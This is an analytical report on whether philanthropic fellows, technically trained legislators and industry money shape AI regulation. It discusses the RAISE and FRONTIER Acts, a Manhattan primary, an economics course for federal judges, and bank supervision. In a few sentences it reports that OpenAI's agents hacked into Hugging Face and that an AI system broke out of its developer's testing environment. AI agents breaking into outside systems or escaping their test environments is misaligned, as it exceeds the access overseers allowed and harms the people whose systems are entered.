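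Philanthropic influence could still become capture if the resulting rules protected the leading companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a 2023 proposal by Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley to require licenses for work on advanced AI would entrench the few companies able to meet its requirements. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller rivals building less dangerous systems.

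Both could be right, depending on which models needed a license. If only the largest did, a start-up would gain an advantage while it built small models but face a new barrier once it tried to build the largest ones. The companies also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said it "looks like picking winners."

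Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, critics would have to show that the industry intended the policy change and helped cause it. A philanthropist who supported a licensing requirement out of sincere fear of a catastrophe would not meet that test alone, but executives who pushed for it to shut out competitors might. Congress has not enacted such a requirement, so there is no policy change to explain.

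The industry could also benefit from issues Congress neglects. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might give AI only "one shot" of attention. If fellows and think tanks used it all on catastrophic risks, companies could escape rules on bias, privacy and copyright without asking to. Hiring more fellows would not solve this if they all had the same priorities.

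Congress has so far looked at more than catastrophic AI risks. In 2026 its members were considering both the GUARD Act, which would require chatbots to verify users' ages, and rules for frontier models. TechCongress (2025) said that its fellows had supported work on age verification and cybersecurity.

The long-term risks also look less remote than they did in 2023, when Venkatasubramanian called the focus on them "speculative science fiction." Irwin noted that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident gives senators a reason to ask whether companies can control their systems, even without a philanthropist's encouragement, though it does not show that AI threatens human survival.

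Fellows could also be subject to a subtler influence, which Kwak describes as cultural capture. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, and many effective altruists worked for leading AI companies. Fellows from the same social circle might trust those companies' safety claims too readily while sincerely favoring strict rules. Checking whether such fellows pressed Anthropic as hard as they pressed Nvidia would test this, but no study appears to have done so.

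### What fellows have changed

The only published evaluation of these programs appears to be Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), which TechCongress commissioned when the organization was small. Shorr interviewed ten fellows and seven of their supervisors. The supervisors praised the fellows, who often became useful within two months. Shorr wrote that the project did not focus on judging performance or looking for weaknesses, and put suggestions about TechCongress' operations in a separate, confidential report.

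| Tool | Fellows who used it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Letters to agencies or companies | 7 |
| Work on hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office | 5 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Amendments | 1 |

Shorr found fellows especially useful when lobbyists and other visitors came to the office, because a fellow could tell whether a technical claim was realistic. In the first month, one fellow noticed that an agency had failed to update privacy protections as the law required. Another called other offices about technology proposals that seemed misguided and sometimes talked them out of the idea. These accounts are the best available evidence that fellows protect offices from bad information, but they come from the fellows and the people who chose to host them.

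The evaluation also suggests that expertise alone may not make a fellow effective. One successful fellow credited being "an activist more than a technologist." Lawmakers may welcome an activist's skills, but checking whether a company's audit works takes different ones, and a fellow's funding source matters more when the fellow acts as an activist than as a technologist.

TechCongress credits its fellows with helping to draft a House report on technology monopolies and to pass the OPEN Government Data Act. Neither appears to favor big technology companies. But TechCongress chose those examples itself, and it acknowledges that a fellow rarely gets a bill passed. No published study compares what offices did with and without a fellow from Horizon or the AAAS cohort.

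Such a study would be possible because most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so some offices try to get a fellow and fail. Researchers could compare the letters, hearings and bills of those offices with those of offices that succeeded, before and after the fellow arrived. The comparison would need to account for earlier work, because fellows may prefer offices already active on technology.

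Data on what fellows do afterward is easier to find but difficult to compare. Horizon says that more than 90% of its former fellows moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. That figure includes jobs outside government, so a fellow who joined a think tank that Open Philanthropy also funded could count as a success. TechCongress says in one place that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, and in another that about a third go to government, a third to civil society groups or think tanks, and a third back to industry in policy jobs. Both statements can be true only if the public sector includes nonprofits.

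TechCongress does not say how many of the last group joined AI companies. Any aide who hopes for such a job, fellow or not, has a reason to please the industry. But a fellow who came from industry and returned to it may have spent a year catching errors that nobody else in the office would have noticed.

TechCongress (2026) counted 35 fellows who had become full-time congressional staff by the end of its 2025 program, about a quarter of those it had placed. One of the 2025 group now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI and export controls, and another works on emerging technologies for the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Once Congress pays their salaries, outside funding is no longer a concern, but they keep their earlier training and contacts.

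In 2023 Travis Moore said that two-thirds of his fellows wanted to remain in Congress but just under a third were able to. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that most fellows leave within a year or two, so offices keep losing the expertise they have just acquired. Employing 15 fellows at Horizon's current pay, including the benefits stipend, would cost Congress about $2.2 million a year, a little over a third of the $6 million that House Democrats requested for the Office of Technology Assessment in 2025.

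## Legislators with technical or industry backgrounds

A legislator who understands AI does not need a fellow to interpret a company's briefing. Few legislators are trained in AI, but two who are, from different parties, wrote some of the most closely watched AI bills of 2025 and 2026.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from Southern California, has a master's degree in AI and founded the video game company FarSight Studios. In 2024 he led the House's bipartisan task force on AI. Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, has a master's degree in computer science and worked as an engineer at Palantir, which sells data software to governments and companies. Bores cited ethical concerns when he left Palantir, according to the Associated Press' *Mamdani proves his power in New York House races* (2026).

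Neither man had worked for a company that trains frontier models, and no outside group paid either man's salary in government. Their careers could still have shaped their views. Their bills only partly fit the expectation that a man who built a small software business would worry about the cost of rules and a man who quit his employer on principle would distrust companies.

### The RAISE Act

Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which both chambers of New York's legislature passed in June 2025. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. These developers would have to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state. Its toughest clause barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

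Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken the bill. She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026.

| | As passed | As signed, with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $100 million spent on computing power for training | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
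| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. AI safety groups such as Encode supported the bill, while trade associations and investors opposed it. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the version Hochul signed, though they still wanted a federal law.

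The amendments brought New York's law close to California's, so a developer can largely use the same safety plan in both states. Consistency between the states is a reasonable public purpose, and it is also what the companies had asked for. Bores's technical knowledge was of limited use at this stage. He could explain what a safety test involves, but the governor could veto the bill, and engineering knowledge doesn't determine how large a fine should be.

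### The draft that would override it

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also provide for independent companies to audit developers' safeguards.

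In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use them. Trahan's office named the frontier laws of New York, California and Illinois among those the bill would "federalize," and said state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's main definitions largely matched those in the state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would therefore have adopted much of what Bores and his counterparts in California had written, while stopping states from going further.

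Congress had already rejected broader preemption. In July 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill, and a later attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill also failed.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, made up of Democrats, said in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment." Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter."

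Groups close to the technology industry supported the draft. The trade association that sponsored the aides' trip to Austin praised it. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado (2026) endorsed the draft's direction but asked for changes in the details.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's main provisions as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, lists four more sponsors, two from each party. The bill sorts companies by size.

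| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents |
| Large | In the past three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent developing AI | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | In the past three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent developing AI | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

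Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an auditor checks each year whether a company follows its own safety framework, which must meet minimum federal requirements, while a verifier assesses whether the framework and the company's other safeguards are good enough. To meet the bill's standard, they must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering how likely and how large each would be.

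Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits but might cause $1 trillion in damage. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected damage is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected damage is $10 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet measure such chances to within a factor of ten, so the result would depend on the verifier's judgment.

This makes the verifier's independence crucial, and the bill tries to protect it. License applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the rules must require them to report their funding sources. An auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, though the company may pay for the audit. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026). The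 secretary could then suspend the model's development or release, and anyone who willfully violated the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill handles computing power oddly, given that a sponsor has a degree in AI. It directs an under secretary of commerce to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" when reviewing the 10²⁶ threshold, but allows the official only to raise it. Better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The sponsors may have chosen the one-way rule deliberately, since it protects smaller companies from an official who wants to regulate more of them. But the bill would not cover a dangerous model that fell below the threshold until Congress changed the law.

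The new preemption clause is narrower than the one in the draft, but it has no end date. It covers state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, where they concern catastrophic risk. States could still pass laws to protect children, enforce general consumer laws and regulate businesses that use AI.

### How each side received it

Many safety advocates changed their minds. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, collected praise from ten people and groups. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said it was meaningfully better than the draft. A sponsor's office chose these comments, so they do not represent general opinion, but most of the speakers had no reason to flatter a Republican bill that preempts state laws. Some do have a stake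 in one provision. Andrew Freedman, for example, runs Fathom, which promotes a market of independent verifiers like the one the bill would create.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* was more critical. The group's president, Brad Carson, objected that preemption would start immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks, so for a time neither state nor federal rules might apply. Carson also objected that companies would still decide whether to release a risky model. New York's legislature had tried to limit that choice, but Hochul's amendments removed the limit.

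TechNet, a technology industry trade association, welcomed the bill's introduction and called the June draft "a constructive starting point," but endorsed neither.

Neither of Obernolte's bills has become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action since. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, pressed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. But Mark's *No AI regulation until next year* (2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, whose committee has the main responsibility for the bill, would not commit to a date and said a vote might have to wait until 2027. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January,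 its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that another committee approved Obernolte's other bill, which would write the federal AI standards office into law, in June.

This record does not fit a simple account of capture. The bill from Obernolte, a former software executive, includes outside audits and an emergency power to stop a model, neither of which is in New York's law as signed. It also includes permanent preemption, which much of the industry has wanted for years. Because Trahan co-wrote the bill, outsiders cannot tell which provisions reflect Obernolte's knowledge, which reflect his politics, and which he accepted to win her support.

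### The Manhattan primary

While Obernolte was negotiating his bill, Bores was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. He was the main target of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. By February the group had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and a committee backed by Anthropic had spent $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

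By the end, super PACs that favor AI safety rules had spent $19 million to support Bores, and Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). A lower figure of about $13 million also circulated, which matches an earlier count. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported more than $10 million from groups partly funded by Anthropic and a $3.5 million pledge from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic.

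Calling the two sides "Anthropic" and "OpenAI" is a simplification. Anthropic backed Public First Action, one of the groups supporting Bores. OpenAI itself did not fund Leading the Future, whose money came from people connected to the company, including its president, Greg Brockman, and from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, a fellow State Assembly member, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had the support of Democratic leaders and benefited from $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Leading the Future had opposed Bores, but Lasher promised much the same rules. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and he supports a moratorium on building data centers.

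Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin may be right, but the $19 million from Bores's supporters could also explain the rise, and Calvin works for a group that favors safety rules.

The order of events matters more for the question of capture. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, Leading the Future started in August, and Anthropic's allies began helping Bores the next year, so their money could not have bought the bill. This sequence fits Hall and Deardorff's view that groups mostly support politicians who already agree with them. Whether Bores would have felt obliged to his backers as a member of Congress is a separate question, which Lasher raised in a debate.

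The spending may also have been aimed at other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted politicians to know that writing AI rules without the industry's input would make them a target, while Public First Action wanted them to know that it would defend them. Legislators who understand AI well enough to write a detailed bill are the most likely to receive either message.

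### Which industry?

Stigler wrote about an industry acquiring its regulation as though its members wanted the same thing, but AI companies and their investors disagree about regulation. Rogelberg reports that Anthropic tentatively supported an amended version of California's first frontier AI bill in 2024 and later endorsed others, while Leading the Future's donors prefer a single national framework with lighter rules. It would suit Leading the Future if Congress moved slowly and there were no state laws, while Anthropic's allies can make progress one state at a time.

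Sincere disagreement explains part of this, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in a dispute over safety. Commercial interests may also contribute. A developer that already publishes a safety framework loses little when a law requires one, and it may gain if rivals have to catch up. An investment firm with stakes in many young companies has more to lose from rules that could later apply to them. Interests can also conflict within one company. OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act as signed while its president was helping to fund attacks on the act's sponsor.

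Advocacy groups also have some ties to this contest. Carson, who criticized the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, helps lead Public First, whose political spending Anthropic has helped fund. His argument about the gap between state and federal rules is sound whoever pays for his group's advertising, but a lawmaker should know about the connection when weighing it.

To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, critics would need to name the companies that wanted a particular clause and show that the clause harms the public. Pointing to industry support is not enough when one part of the industry is spending millions to defeat a candidate backed by another part.

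### Does a technical background predict policy?

Obernolte and Bores differ in party, office and constituents as well as career, so comparing them cannot show how their training affected their positions. A Republican from inland California and a Democrat from Manhattan would probably disagree about state power even without that training.

Party does not fully explain lawmakers' positions on preemption, since Trahan, a Democrat, accepted it and Roy, a Republican, rejected it. A Tech Oversight Project poll found that 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed their efforts to weaken state laws on catastrophic risk, according to Gizmodo. If the poll is right, constituents' views do not explain Obernolte's position either. But the project campaigns against large technology companies, and the word "weaken" invites a negative answer.

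Legislators without technical training reached similar positions. Lasher, a longtime government official, backed the same state law as Bores. None of the other five sponsors of the FRONTIER Act is known for a background in AI research. Several cited recent events. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. This suggests that technical training affects who writes a bill and how well it works more than it affects who supports it.

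Better evidence comes from professions with many members in office. *The Role of Lawyer-Legislators in Shaping the Law* (Matter and Stutzer, 2015) examined 64 votes in Congress and state legislatures between 1995 and 2014 on the right to sue for damages. Lawyers were less likely than other legislators to vote for limits on lawsuits and more likely to vote to expand the right to sue. The difference remained after accounting for ideology, so in this case occupation predicted votes.

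The lawyers may have been protecting their profession's income, or they may have understood better than their colleagues what lawsuits achieve. Matter and Stutzer favor the first explanation, partly because the pattern was especially strong among lawyers whose term limits would soon force them out of office, and who had more reason to think about returning to legal practice. It may also matter where a technically trained legislator expects to work next. A legislator who hoped to join an AI company would resemble the departing lawyers more than Obernolte or Bores does.

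Voting records don't include bills that never reach the floor, and a committee chair who once worked in an industry can help it by not scheduling a hearing. Researchers can instead study which bills a legislature takes up. *What Happens When Insurers Make Insurance Laws?* (2019), by Hansen, Carnes and Gray, compares the number of insurance professionals in state legislatures with the insurance bills those legislatures considered. Insurance suits this method because many agents and brokers serve in state legislatures. Few AI engineers do, so a similar study of AI bills could not separate the effect of legislators' training from the effects of party and district.

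Surveys offer a larger sample of people who understand AI, though the people surveyed are not legislators. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of more than 5,000 American adults.

| Opinion | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
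| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Worry more that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

Experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect good results from AI, but about as likely to want more control and to fear weak regulation. Knowing how AI works does not seem to turn people against rules. A legislature with more engineers might be more hopeful about AI and still want to regulate it, as Obernolte says he does.

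The experts Pew surveyed chose their field, so their optimism may have come before their expertise. About six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with about four in ten at private companies. Experts may choose employers they already trust, or come to trust them on the job. In either case, an engineer's work history, as well as their technical knowledge, can help voters predict how they will judge the AI industry.

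## An economics course for federal judges

The most direct evidence of what expert training does to officials comes from judges. Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of American federal judges took an intensive course in economics. Economists later compared the judges' rulings before and after the course. The judges decided cases on pollution, labor and antitrust (the law against monopolies), and the companies that helped pay for the course often had a stake in such cases.

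### The course

Henry Manne, a law professor, started the Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976 at the University of Miami's Law and Economics Center, which later moved to George Mason University. *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges* (Butler 1999) is the institute's most detailed history. Butler, a former director of the center, calls Manne a mentor and close friend but says he eventually resigned in anger.

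The first class brought 19 judges to a resort on Key Largo, Florida, for two and a half weeks. Manne then cut the course to two weeks. The center paid all the judges' expenses and invited their families. Classes met six days a week and sometimes ran from 9 in the morning until 10 at night.

The lectures covered supply and demand, property rights, monopoly, regulation and some statistics. The teachers included Milton Friedman, the best-known advocate of free markets, and Paul Samuelson, a Nobel laureate who favored a larger role for government. Samuelson used to tell the judges he was there to provide "ideological balance," but he lectured on personal investing and free trade. George Priest, a law professor who often taught in the program, observed that Manne kept the liberal economists to topics where their politics hardly mattered, such as supply and demand.

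Foundations and corporations paid for the course. In 1980 *The Washington Post* counted 105 corporate contributors, including Exxon, Ford, Pfizer and U.S. Steel. Most of the judges quoted in the *Post* said they had not known about the corporate money, according to The Intercept's *Corporate-Funded Judicial Boot Camp Made Sitting Federal Judges More Conservative*. Judges who did not know about it could not take it into account when weighing what they were taught. Manne later recalled asking eleven large companies for $10,000 each in letters that "related it heavily to antitrust," and all eleven paid within weeks.

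In August 1980 a judicial ethics committee ruled that judges could accept such trips if they disclosed them and attended on the same terms as other applicants, but that attending would be improper if a sponsor was involved, or likely to be involved, in a lawsuit on a related subject. Butler treats the opinion as a vindication. That is a generous reading, because the course taught monopoly and regulation, and some of the 105 companies were nearly always in federal court.

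### Comparing judges before and after

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026) combines attendance records with two sets of decisions. The first is the published opinions of the federal appeals courts from 1970 to 2005. Three-judge panels decide these cases, and the Supreme Court reviews fewer than 1% of them. The second is about a million criminal sentences that trial judges imposed from 1992 to 2003.

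Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend, so simply comparing graduates with other judges would mislead. A within-judge comparison avoids this problem by comparing each judge's later decisions with their earlier ones, so that party, upbringing and temperament cancel out. Suppose a judge votes against regulators in 50% of cases before the course and 65% after it. If a colleague on the same court, who took the course in a different year, goes from 40% to 45% over the same period, the estimated effect of the course is ten points. The other five probably reflect changes that affected the whole court.

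Courts also assign most cases to judges at random, so graduates did not simply receive different cases. Ash and colleagues found that attending the course had no effect on how many economics cases a judge heard.

The remaining danger is that judges signed up just as their views were changing, but Manne's admission rule reduces it. He took applicants in the order they applied, partly to avoid being accused of recruiting judges whom donors had singled out. From 1977 until the late 1980s, more judges applied than he had places for. Late applicants had to wait for a later session, so when a judge attended depended partly on the queue. Among judges who attended, the appointing president's party did not predict the year they went.

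The queue helps to explain when judges attended, but not who applied. Judges who never attended already wrote and voted differently from future attendees, so Ash and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. As a result, the main comparison of prison sentences uses only about 71,000 of the million.

### What changed

The researchers measured economics language with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words with related meanings get similar numbers. They scored each opinion by its closeness to terms such as "efficiency" and "externalities." The table shows the published estimates for the first five or six years after the course. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

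| Outcome | Change after the course | Plausible range | Decisions compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeals opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | +0.10 to +0.61 | 5,267 |
| Votes against labor and environmental agencies | +16 percentage points | +3 to +29 | 2,639 |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | +6 percentage points | +1 to +12 | 70,784 |
| Length of prison sentences | +20% | 0 to +43% | 70,448 |
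| Votes against antitrust claims | +1 percentage point | −29 to +32 | 313 |

The change in votes against the agencies matters most for the question of capture, but its size is doubtful. The average rate of such votes across all judges is 87%, according to an appendix, and a judge who started there could not raise the rate by 16 points. The estimate also depends on weighting each judge equally in each year, however few cases the judge heard. When every vote counts equally, the effect disappears (−1 point). Ash and colleagues reply that the course had the largest effects in the early years, when courts heard fewer cases, and that the result holds when they limit the weight of judges with very few cases.

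Judges were already voting against the agencies more often in the three years before they attended the course. That rise disappears in several other versions of the analysis, but the researchers concede they cannot rule out that judges enrolled while already becoming more conservative.

The sentencing result has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the appeals court findings. It holds when every sentence counts equally and when the comparison includes judges who never attended. But the sentencing records begin in 1992, when the course no longer had a queue. Butler lists classes of 20 judges in 1992 and 14 in 1993, below Manne's target of 25. The argument that the queue determined when each judge attended therefore supports the findings on appeals courts but not the finding on prison sentences.

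Some judges said the course influenced their rulings. Judge E. Grady Jolly wrote that it gave him "a sound theoretical and rational structure" for decisions. In 1993 Jolly rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's plan to make local companies pay for a new water supply after the groundwater was polluted, and courts have cited that ruling more than 200 times. But nobody can tell from one case how he would have ruled without the course.

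### How the findings changed between drafts

The study circulated for years before publication, and some of its best-known claims did not last. The Intercept described a 2018 draft, and Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) presented a later version in the working paper of the same title.

| Subject | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Votes against labor and environmental agencies | Up about 5 points (2018) | Up about 16 points |
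| Share of the rise in judicial conservatism due to the course | 28% to 42% (2018) | 10% |
| Effect on colleagues who did not attend | They picked up the language (2018) | Little evidence of any |
| Antitrust | Some evidence of weaker enforcement (2022) | Mostly too imprecise to tell |
| Sentencing | Gap widest after a 2005 ruling gave judges more discretion (2022) | Analysis ends in 2003 |

The 2022 summary also listed more conservative decisions in economics cases among the main findings, but the published summary does not. The published text still estimates that conservative votes in these cases rose by 30 points soon after the course, but that estimate is based on only 800 votes. Over judges' whole careers, the estimate falls to 5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The 10% figure in the table is based on that 5-point estimate, so it is closer to an illustration than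 a measurement.

In the published analysis, judges did not write or vote differently when more of their colleagues had attended the course or when they sat on a panel with a graduate. Whether training spreads to colleagues matters for any plan to teach only a few members of a legislature.

The economist Siying Cao's study of federal trial courts casts doubt on whether the course taught judges to write like economists. It found that a judge's law school education predicted economic language, while training after appointment did not. The two results may be compatible, because in the published study the effect on language fades over judges' careers and disappears once the comparison includes judges who never attended, many of whom could have learned the same ideas elsewhere.

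### Facts or an outlook

A course can teach a judge factual claims that evidence could prove wrong. It can also pass on an outlook, meaning a view about which costs matter, whose claims deserve suspicion and how much regulation is too much. A single lecture can easily move from one to the other. Armen Alchian, one of the main teachers, told a class that he would refuse to crush a capsule that would magically clean all the air in Los Angeles, because poor Black tenants would then pay $20 more a month in rent. The effect on rents is a factual claim, but treating it as a reason to leave the air dirty is a value judgment, since someone else might clean the air and help the tenants with the rent.

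The program's defenders say it taught the first kind of thing. Manne insisted that economists of all schools agreed on the basic theory, and when judges asked how to use it in court, he told them "that's your problem." When judges pressed Samuelson in evening discussions, he admitted that he disagreed with the other teachers about the proper role of government but not about how markets work. Judge Vaughn Walker, who attended in the 1990s, told Guo, in *How economics retreats made a strong impression on federal judges*, that people try to brainwash judges all the time, so judges have learned to be skeptical. Many Democratic appointees, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, praised the course.

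There is some evidence that judges gained skill. Baye and Wright reported in 2011 that litigants were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. That could mean the decisions were better, or that the losing side expected to face appeals judges who had taken the same course.

Other evidence suggests that the course gave judges an outlook more than factual knowledge. Ginsburg thanked Manne for explaining regression analysis, a basic statistical method, but graduates' opinions used no more statistical language than before, and perhaps less. The graduates adopted economic concepts but not, as far as their opinions show, the tools economists use to test claims. Factual learning also does not easily explain the rise in prison sentences. Criminal law was a minor part of the course, and economics does not clearly favor prison, which is costly for taxpayers and prisoners'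 families, so a judge could have left with an argument for shorter sentences.

The researchers see the teachers' influence in the results for drug crimes, since Friedman usually opened his lectures by arguing for legalizing drugs. Prison sentences rose 5 points for drug crimes and 8 points for other crimes, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show a real difference.

Judge Robert Carter, who called himself a social progressive and thought the economists had "Neanderthal views" on race and social policy, wrote that his views had not changed but that he had learned to measure the cost of a social good against the gain. The habit of asking about costs first goes beyond knowing that they exist. It is an outlook, and it can change a decision in a close case even when a judge's politics stay the same.

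In 2022 Ash and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out either explanation and that both might be true. In the published version, they put more weight on the persuasive power of economics. They argue that skeptical judges would have seen through plain propaganda, but that they trusted economists who had academic reputations to protect.

Neither version shows which rulings were better. If the agencies had been overreaching, more votes against them would be an improvement. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that policy moved away from the public interest, and the study doesn't measure that. The study does supply part of the evidence of intent that most allegations of capture lack, because Manne promoted the course to companies as valuable in antitrust. But the researchers found the least change in antitrust. The clearest change in the trial courts was in prison sentences,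 and the corporate donors had little obvious to gain from that.

The study also cannot separate the effect of the funding from that of the content, because every judge took much the same course, under the same organizer and with the same kinds of donors. If unions had paid for identical lectures, the results might have been the same. The donors may have had influence mainly by choosing which economics the judges heard. Guo reports that Suresh Naidu, a co-author of the study, considers much of that teaching too simple and now outdated.

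### From judges to legislators

Federal judges hold office for life and have no constituents, so they risk little by changing their minds. A legislator who leaves a course convinced that AI audits work must still consider party leaders, donors and voters. Training might therefore change a legislator's votes less than a judge's rulings.

Elected officials do respond to information, however. In an experiment that Ash and colleagues cite, Hjort and colleagues randomly chose which Brazilian mayors would hear research findings on particular policies. Those who heard them updated their beliefs and changed their policies. But hearing specific findings is closer to learning facts than to studying a school of thought for two weeks.

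Judges also work under checks that legislators lack. They hear lawyers for both sides, appeals judges publish their reasons, and the losing side can appeal. If a graduate of the course applied a bad economic argument to an environmental case, the agency's lawyers could attack it. A legislator can hear a company's account of AI safety, write a clause based on it and never explain why. Fewer people could therefore notice if a course had slanted a legislator's outlook.

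The measured effects also come from an unusually long course. Manne believed that a seminar of two or three days would do more harm than good, although the Law & Economics Center later offered a three-day *Short Course on Economics for Judges* (2019). Courses and company trips for congressional aides usually last days, not weeks. Such short programs may make one side's arguments familiar without teaching anyone how to test a claim. Legislators also hear from lobbyists all year, so the effect of any single course on them is harder to isolate.

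Manne's center ran a course for congressional aides in 1975, a year before its first course for judges, but Butler records no results from it. A legislature could test whether teachers' ties influence students by randomly assigning applicants for an AI course to classes with the same syllabus, some taught by company engineers and others by independent researchers. If the two groups later wrote different audit rules, the teachers' ties would be the likely reason. Nobody can establish whether teachers' ties had a similar effect on the judges.

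## Bank supervision before and after the 2008 crisis

A bank examiner may spend years with the same bank, far longer than the two weeks federal judges spent with Manne's economists. At the largest American banks, the main federal agency supervising the bank usually keeps a team of its own employees on site. Some of them later take jobs in the industry, as part of the revolving door between government and the companies it oversees.

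*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) distinguishes supervision from regulation. Regulators write rules that apply to many banks, while supervisors inspect particular banks and make them fix what is wrong. After an examination, supervisors give the bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 means few concerns, and supervisors usually handle any problems through private agreements. Banks rated 3 or worse often face formal orders, which the agency publishes. Outsiders therefore see the serious disputes but not the small decisions that came before them.

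Supervising banks takes technical knowledge, because an examiner who cannot question a bank's risk model has to accept its results. Before 2008 many banks measured risk with a statistic called value at risk. If a bank's one-day value at risk at the 99% level is $50 million, its model predicts a larger loss on about one trading day in 100. The figure does not show how much larger, and a model built on years of rising house prices may badly underestimate losses when prices fall.

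### How supervisors came to agree with the banks

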